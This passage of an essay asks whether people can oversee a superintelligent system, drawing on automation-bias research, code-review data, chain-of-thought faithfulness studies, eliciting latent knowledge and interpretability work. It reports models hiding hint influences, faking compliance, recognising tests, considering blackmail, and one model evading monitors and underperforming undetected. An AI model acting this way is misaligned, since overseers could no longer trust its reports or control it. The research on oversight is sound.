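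Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In the classic experiment, reported in Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Bainbridge's "can't" is therefore rather strong, since people still caught most of the double steps. But they knew exactly what to look for, and it happened many times in a session, so a monitor who waits three years for an unfamiliar failure has a harder job.

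Operators could rely on an alarm, but Bainbridge asks who would notice if it stopped working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump is wearing out, a controller can run it harder and keep the pressure normal until the pump reaches its limit. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at compensating, so its overseers might see normal water pressure until just before a serious failure.

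Bainbridge's most important argument is that operators may be unable to recognise when a computer is wrong. The computer may be in charge because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, so if the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should accept the operator's view. She concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task". If operators must check the details, she argues, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Otherwise they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

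Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, makes people worse at recognising problems even when the evidence is simple. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that alerted them to events requiring a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid was imperfect but the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

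Reliability can increase the bias. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to handle several simulated flight tasks while an automatic system watched the engines. People detected 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when its reliability was constant. People who only had to monitor did far better, which is a good argument for giving overseers a single job. But these sessions were short, and anyone who looked could easily see the failures. People would be much more tempted to stop checking a superintelligence that had been right for ten years, and they might miss its failures even if they did check.

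### Programmers and their AI agents

Software development offers the best current evidence about how people supervise AI agents, because programmers already delegate long tasks to agents, but that evidence is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study what people do at work.

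*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study, had 36 participants complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, meaning a fault with no on-screen warning. The researchers recorded where participants looked and what they did, and asked how confident they were. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, while others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

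*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that testing before release can't cover everything a flexible agent might do. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while the agents work. A programmer could reasonably do this with one agent for an afternoon, but people are too slow to supervise a system that takes a billion actions a day this way.

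*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers attribute a smaller rise, of about 1.5 times, to AI itself, but this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

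The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. There was too much code for the people available, and reviewers didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

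Yet the share of changes that were reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly, and follow-up fixes showed no sign of trouble either. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that much of the lost review may not have been catching many serious bugs. But developers revert a change only after somebody has found a fault in it. If fewer people examine the code, a steady revert rate could mean that it contains no more faults than before or that people are finding a smaller share of them. He and colleagues add that reverts don't capture slow problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A flat revert rate also doesn't show that the reviewers still understood what they approved, and people overseeing a system would need that understanding when something unfamiliar went wrong.

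This was one company with generous AI budgets, and wider data are less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers looked at around 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent among projects active throughout. This group's rate was about 50 per cent before agents were in use, so AI doesn't explain all of the shortfall. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI received no explicit review. People who didn't own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with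 less scrutiny than core members did, which is the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

None of these programmers was overseeing a superintelligence, and most could have understood the code with enough time. Their difficulties came mainly from volume and inattention. People overseeing a system whose plans they couldn't follow would still face these difficulties, in addition to not understanding the plans.

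Laws that require human oversight are often based on the assumption that people can provide it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the functions the policies give them. He argues that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look legitimate and by shifting responsibility to front-line staff. Instead, he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Most of his evidence concerns fairly simple tools such as risk scores. People are unlikely to do better at overseeing a system much more intelligent than they are, so his demand for evidence in advance seems even more reasonable for a superintelligent system.

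### The Ohio alarms

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what happens when the people monitoring a system lose their instruments without knowing it. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 14:14. Nothing in the control room indicated this, and a screen without new alarms looks much like one when the grid is running normally. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators took more than an hour to realise that their alarms had failed. By about 16:13 the blackout had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving some 50 million people without power.

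These operators had the authority to act and, for much of that period, enough time to do so. They might have recognised the danger at once if they had seen it, but they lacked accurate information, and their training had given them little reason to distrust a screen that showed no alarms. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted failed servers but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

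A neighbouring utility with its own instruments telephoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators gave the call little weight because their own system showed nothing wrong. If a single system ran all infrastructure, there would be no neighbouring utility to make that call, and the system would also run the sensors, the screens and the telephone network. Using other AI systems as monitors would not help if they read the same sensors. The overseers would need their own river gauges and a separate radio network for reporting the readings. They would also need to trust those readings even when every screen in the control room showed something different.

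## Can the system be asked to explain itself?

The drought board could use independent gauges to measure how much water is in the river, but only the system can explain why farms should lose 30 per cent rather than 15, so the board would ask it. Today's language models answer such questions fluently, and a superintelligence presumably would too, but the board would still have to work out how far to trust the answer.

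An explanation could fail the board in four ways. The system might lie, for instance by reporting that the valley's orchards will recover when it forecasts that they will die. It might not know its own reasons and give a plausible but wrong account of them. It might simplify in good faith, cutting ten million steps to two pages and leaving out the one assumption the order depends on. Or the board might be persuaded by an explanation it didn't understand. Perfect alignment would presumably rule out lying, but the other three failures could still happen.

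### The diamond and the reservoir

A system's lies are hardest to catch when they concern things people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem through an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by operating many sensors and machines. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches for sequences whose forecast footage would look good to people and carries out the best one. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked perfect.

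But the predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast what the camera would show afterwards. An obvious remedy is to train another component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can't supply correct answers about plans that fool them, so they can only train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that its answers are also truthful in the hard ones.

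Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and training rewards them equally. They differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when an honest answer matters. If people mislabel even a few of the simple cases, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

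Training wouldn't necessarily produce the human simulator. The predictor has already modeled the situation, and translating that model may well be the most natural way to answer questions. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they can't rely on this one until someone can show which reporter training would produce.

A reservoir could pose the same problem without any tampering. Suppose the level sensor reads normal, but silt now fills a third of the reservoir. The system that runs the dam predicts how quickly the level falls when the gates open, so its predictions have to reflect the smaller volume of water. The drought board asks whether the city has 60 days of water left. A direct translator would answer that it has 40, while a human simulator would answer yes, because an engineer who saw a normal reading and the original survey would believe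 so. If engineers had trained the reporter only on reservoirs recently surveyed by sonar, either kind of reporter would have a record that looked perfect. A planner that searches for normal readings would also be unlikely to suggest dredging, because the reading is already normal.

A new sonar survey would settle this question. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are useful, but they don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect against one's own system. Sensors also can't show what the valley will be like in ten years.

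In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress on recovering what a system knows and people don't, or understand clearly why the problem was hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by EleutherAI, a research group that took up the problem, still describes no sure way to solve it. Narrower results are more encouraging. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint planted in a question. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a second model that read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better. So a model can hold information about its own decision that people would miss by reading its text. But the researchers knew where the hints were and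 could check the probes' predictions.

### Hints planted in exam questions

Many current models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like the explanation overseers want, since the model produces it while reaching its decision rather than afterwards. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they influence the answer themselves and check whether that influence appears in the text.

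*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. The model answers a question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If it switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was no sign of honesty. When training led models to exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

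Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of these. The worst model managed 40 per cent and the best 90. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
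|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models fairly often disclosed hints that involved breaking rules, but were much less likely to disclose social pressure. This is a problem for a public board, whose members might never hear that an order matches what a powerful minister is known to want, or that the system is repeating last year's decision.

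The rise from 25 or 39 per cent to 70 shouldn't be read as progress. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39 per cent in the earlier test, scored 75 in Young's, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. Two ways of judging the same responses gave averages of 70 and 83 per cent. The exact rate is uncertain, but on any of these figures, if the system didn't mention an improper influence on an order, the board couldn't take that as evidence that there was none.

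What overseers learn also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. A cruder count, based on keywords, found mentions of the hint in the reasoning about 88 per cent of the time and in the final answer only about 29 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but in none of its answers. A board that asks for a short summary may therefore miss important information that the model included in its reasoning.

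Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. For example, a model may give the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and support it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it sometimes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning affect what follows. It finds that how much the written reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task, which suggests that results from easy questions may not apply well to hard ones.

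### Readable reasoning, while it lasts

Difficulty matters because most current models are transformers, which can pass information through only a fixed number of stages for each piece of text they write. Longer reasoning has to go through the text itself, which serves as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives overseers a valuable but fragile opportunity to monitor the reasoning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute contributed to the paper, so it is about as close to a joint position as competing laboratories have come on this subject.

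Some tasks require a model to think out loud, while on others it merely tends to. Oversight is more reliable when thinking out loud is required, because a model that has to write down a complicated sabotage plan can't stop writing and still carry it out. Monitoring has also been useful when models merely tend to think out loud. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and have noted that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Monitoring is incomplete in both cases, since the visible text may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere.

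Ordinary engineering decisions could end the opportunity to oversee a system by reading its reasoning. If training rewards only correct final answers, the written reasoning may gradually become unreadable. If developers train the reasoning to look acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable text without changing how it decides. Newer designs that reason in internal numbers might not write anything down. Korbak and colleagues hesitate to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because a company that publishes it has a reason to train it to look safe.

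*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that developers could track. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. In October 2025 several leading models scored well on both. But these tests showed how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues stress that they can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor. For a superintelligence the two measures would probably also conflict, because the board could read the drought order's reasoning only if most of it were left out.

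In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring had become harder with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. When they asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. In one evaluation, according to model documentation quoted by Gizmodo, telling Astra that a monitor was present could be enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

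In most of these tests, people had instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. It also saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference is reasonable, but finding no hidden messages isn't very reassuring if the model is good at hiding them. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" by the trend because reading the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

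The argument from necessity may not apply well to a superintelligence. It assumes the task is hard for the system, and as models do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require them to write anything down. Dividing a river basin's water is hard for a ministry, but a superintelligence might do it the way people add two small numbers, without writing out any steps.

### What models can report about themselves

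Even an honest system can report only what it can observe about itself. Language models sometimes misdescribe how they do calculations. Their training data also contain many human descriptions of thinking, so they can produce a convincing account of their own thoughts that isn't based on any self-observation.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for a way to tell real self-observation from imitation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he recorded a model's internal activity as it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity for a control text. This left a pattern representing something like "all capitals". He added the pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported this before the pattern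 had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials when Lindsey injected nothing, so a positive report was worth taking seriously. Lindsey warns that the ability is "highly unreliable", and that the models may invent details beyond the concept itself, such as how intense the thought felt.

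Follow-up work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is more limited than it first appeared. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete concepts instead. Macar and Yang (2026) again found modest detection rates and no false positives. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked the ability, which emerged during later training, so developers could perhaps strengthen it. Even so, a system that can notice a foreign pattern may still be unable to tell why it chose 30 per cent over 15.

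OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their misconduct. A version of GPT-5 Thinking can follow its answer with a confession, a list of the instructions that applied with an assessment of whether the answer followed them and where the model was unsure. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed word counts after the sentences as though it had complied, then reported in the confession that it hadn't.

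In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11 per cent if the model misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in 10 per cent. OpenAI's account gives no average for false alarms, in which the model complies but confesses anyway. Without one, nobody can tell whether there would be too many needless confessions for auditors to handle.

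A more impressive result came when the researchers deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers. The same grader scored its confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it broke its instructions. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. In terms of the vault example, this assumes that training produces the direct translator.

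Telling the truth is probably easier than lying when the grader can count the words. The grader couldn't check a false story about the valley's future this way, so telling the truth might not be easier there. Most of the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. That is good news about the model's intentions, but honesty training would not get a system to confess to an error it hasn't noticed.

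### Persuaded but not informed

The person judging the system's explanation can also fail, because AI can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, it raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence in the pound compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

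The advantage seems to come mainly from the number of claims the AI makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also couldn't tell how much was false, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

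These were paid participants discussing politics with strangers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A board of engineers might be more resistant, although the AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points instead of about 7. The effects also faded, with an initial shift of about 13 points shrinking to 2 points after five to ten months. That fading would do very little to protect a board that votes the same afternoon, though it is somewhat reassuring for an electorate.

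A convincing explanation is evidence that an order is good only if the system would have explained a bad order less convincingly, so the more persuasive the system is, the weaker that evidence becomes. Suppose 90 per cent of the system's orders are good. If the board finds the explanation convincing for 95 per cent of good orders and 30 per cent of bad ones, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the order is good from 90 to about 97 per cent. If the system is so persuasive that the figures are 99 and 97 per cent, the chance stays at about 90 per cent, even though the board will feel much surer after the presentation.

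The system doesn't have to lie for this to happen. Over years of approvals, it could learn which explanations get its orders approved and become extremely persuasive without anyone intending it. This would help its good and bad orders equally. Hackenburg and colleagues point to a practical defence, which is to make the system explain itself briefly and slowly, but a shorter explanation is more likely to leave out an important assumption.

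### What an explanation is good for

Asking is still worthwhile if the board treats the answer as a set of claims to test. If an explanation depends on farmers having wells, somebody can drive out and check that the wells exist. If it predicts a certain flow at the power station by Thursday, the board can compare the prediction with a gauge that the system doesn't control. The board should get such predictions in writing before it votes, when the system can't yet fit them to the result. The human simulator limits what these checks can establish, however. A reporter that tells people what they would believe will also be right about everything they can check, so a long record of correct predictions about gauges is weaker evidence than it seems about the state of the valley in ten years.

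Cross-examination can reveal a little more. The board could ask the same question in opposite forms, in separate sessions with no shared information, and look for contradictory arguments. It could ask what would have changed the decision, then change that one input and run the planning again. It could also borrow the researchers' method and plant a hint. If adding a note that the minister favours the city changes the order, and the explanation never mentions the note, the board has learned that the note affected the order and that the explanation left this out. All these checks need a test copy of the system, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The board would also have trouble thinking of the right questions, which is one reason researchers have proposed letting a second AI system ask them.

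Questions are probably most useful for finding honest mistakes. Researchers who read models' reasoning have found bugs in their own tests that hadn't shown up in the scores, and OpenAI's confessions are meant to include uncertainties and difficult judgements as well as violations. Suppose the system running the reservoir had no information about the silt after all, because it was new to the dam and had relied on the original survey. If its explanation gave the survey's date, an engineer who had seen the mud could object without following the rest of the plan.

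## Can overseers look inside the system and understand what they find?

If a system's explanations don't mention the silt in a reservoir, the numbers it computes with may still contain that information. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find such information. But the drought board could get an accurate account of the system's reasons and still not understand them.

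### From numbers to meanings

A language model processes text in short pieces, mostly words or parts of words, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each piece. Researchers can easily record these numbers exactly, which is the first step in interpretability.

Second, researchers look for patterns. A single number rarely means much, so they look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. They may compare the model's activity on texts about spiders with its activity on other texts, or use a program that sorts large amounts of recorded activity into recurring directions, called features. Third, they label each direction, usually based on the texts in which it is strongest or the words it makes the model more likely to write. The label is only a guess, so the fourth step is to test it by strengthening, weakening or replacing the direction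 and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied all four steps to Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. They calculate how a small change in h, the list of numbers at one layer, changes y, the list at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this effect (∂y/∂h) over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. They then multiply a recorded h by J and convert the result into a ranked list of words, using the same method as the model's own last step. The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the peculiarities of one text.

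In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

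Swapping the intermediate idea, the animal, took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model worked out the animal first, and that the spider direction didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

A successful swap is strong evidence that a direction helps cause the answer and that its label is roughly right, at least for the questions tested. It leaves much unexplained, including how the model got from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The lens also lists ideas without showing how they relate. If it showed "orchards", "drought" and "sacrifice" while the system planned the water order, the board couldn't tell whether the system was planning to sacrifice the orchards or to avoid doing so.

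### How much of the computation the lens covers

The directions that the lens can read never explain more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and about 25 of them are meaningfully active at any moment. However, they have a disproportionate effect on the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the unspoken ideas without using the lens, then split each into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, did so in only 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part.

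Anthropic researchers compare the part of a language model's processing that they can read to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the brain in which a small selection of mental activity becomes available to many processes at once. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this workspace while a model processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic says the workspace is not involved in most of what a language model does.

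That is a serious limitation for overseers. Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict which tasks will use the workspace, and they warn that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass it, as fluent Spanish does. A system that ran all infrastructure would have divided water between farms and cities a great many times, so issuing the drought order could well be this kind of practised work.

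The lens has still revealed things that a model's behaviour did not show. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model blackmailed the executive in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the directions for words to do with tests and simulations, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. An overseer who watched only the original behaviour would have seen no blackmail, but the model behaved well partly because it had recognised the test.

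All this is Anthropic's work on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is useful but far from an independent check of these numbers.

### A dependable check or one layer among several

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He compared the ideal tool to a brain scan. About ten days later Neel Nanda, who led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda thought the research was well worth doing but expected it to be one imperfect layer of defence among several. The methods make errors that are hard to measure, and a failure to find deception is weak evidence that there is none.

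Both could be right, because a tool can detect most problems and still miss the one that a capable system has hidden. Detecting most problems may be a great improvement for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but a board responsible for a planet's water also needs to know about the problems the tool misses.

The workspace study fits Nanda's view better so far. Swaps succeeded 70 per cent of the time on questions whose hidden step the researchers already knew, and nobody can convert that figure into a rate for catching harmful plans. But the blackmail test supports Amodei's hope that looking inside a system can reveal things that watching its behaviour never would.

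An imperfect check is more useful if it catches bad orders that the other checks miss. Suppose reading the system's written reasoning misses 30 per cent of bad orders and the lens also misses 30 per cent. Together they would miss 9 per cent if their failures were independent, but 30 per cent if they missed the same orders. Some overlap seems likely, because one method reads the words the model produces and the other reads the words it is disposed to produce. Both methods might miss a harmful habit that never involved anything the model could put into words.

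### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even a perfect tool for looking inside the system would be useful only if people could understand the concepts it revealed. The best evidence on this comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the program's internal activity and human chess concepts. This suggests that a system that learns very differently from people can still arrive at some of the same concepts.

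In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people didn't already have. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve things the program had learned late.

AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers compared the program's internal numbers in the line of play it preferred (z⁺) with those in worse lines it had considered (z⁻). They looked for a direction v that was at least as strong in the preferred line at every step, meaning v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. For ideas that involve avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size,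 which favours simple directions.

They then removed candidates in two stages. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. If the concept was useful, the early version should improve more than it did when trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second stage kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

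The pupils were four of the world's best chess players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried a set of puzzles, were taught by seeing AlphaZero's preferred lines for that set, and then tried a new set. Each set usually had four puzzles. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and the researchers found them hard to put into words.

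| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the concepts involved a bishop move that looked like a waste of time. White attacks with the bishop, Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. But the pawn move leaves Black's king less protected. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and end up with the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

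Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move it) of 0.12, but it seems to be at least 0.3 when calculated from their own counts. The gain probably isn't luck, but it is less certain than they suggest. They call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have primed players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles would have helped settle this.

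Because of the heavy filtering, we also can't infer from the grandmasters' success how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people. The researchers deliberately kept concepts that a weaker program could learn, although some of the candidates they discarded were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the players became better at predicting the program, which isn't quite the same as being able to judge it. An oversight board that learned to predict the system's water orders might approve them faster without being any more likely to notice a bad one.

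### Why chess is a favourable case

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a new idea is useful there than in science or medicine. Chess has 64 squares, fixed rules, no hidden information and an agreed definition of winning. Anyone who doubts a move can play the position out against a strong program as often as they like. Players also have centuries of shared concepts to build on, and they already learn new ones from puzzles.

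Almost none of this applies to the drought order. It involves soil, prices, machinery and the future choices of thousands of farmers. People disagree about whether a living valley is worth more than a cheaper electricity supply, and nobody can replay the decade with a smaller cut. The overseers would also be learning while the system went on making decisions, so a misunderstanding could do more harm than a grandmaster's wrong answer to a puzzle.

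Schut and colleagues put the human pupils in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players and chose them because they were likely to be able to understand AlphaZero's ideas. Few public boards have members who are as likely to understand the ideas of a superintelligence that plans the world's water, power and transport together.

### Examining the people in charge

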